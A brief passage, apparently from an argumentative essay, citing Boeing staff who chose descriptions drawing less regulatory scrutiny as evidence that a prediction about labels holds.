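The objections are weaker against the prediction about labels. Boeing was a private company with a real regulator, many lawyers and hundreds of lives at stake in every aircraft, and its staff still chose the description that would bring less scrutiny.
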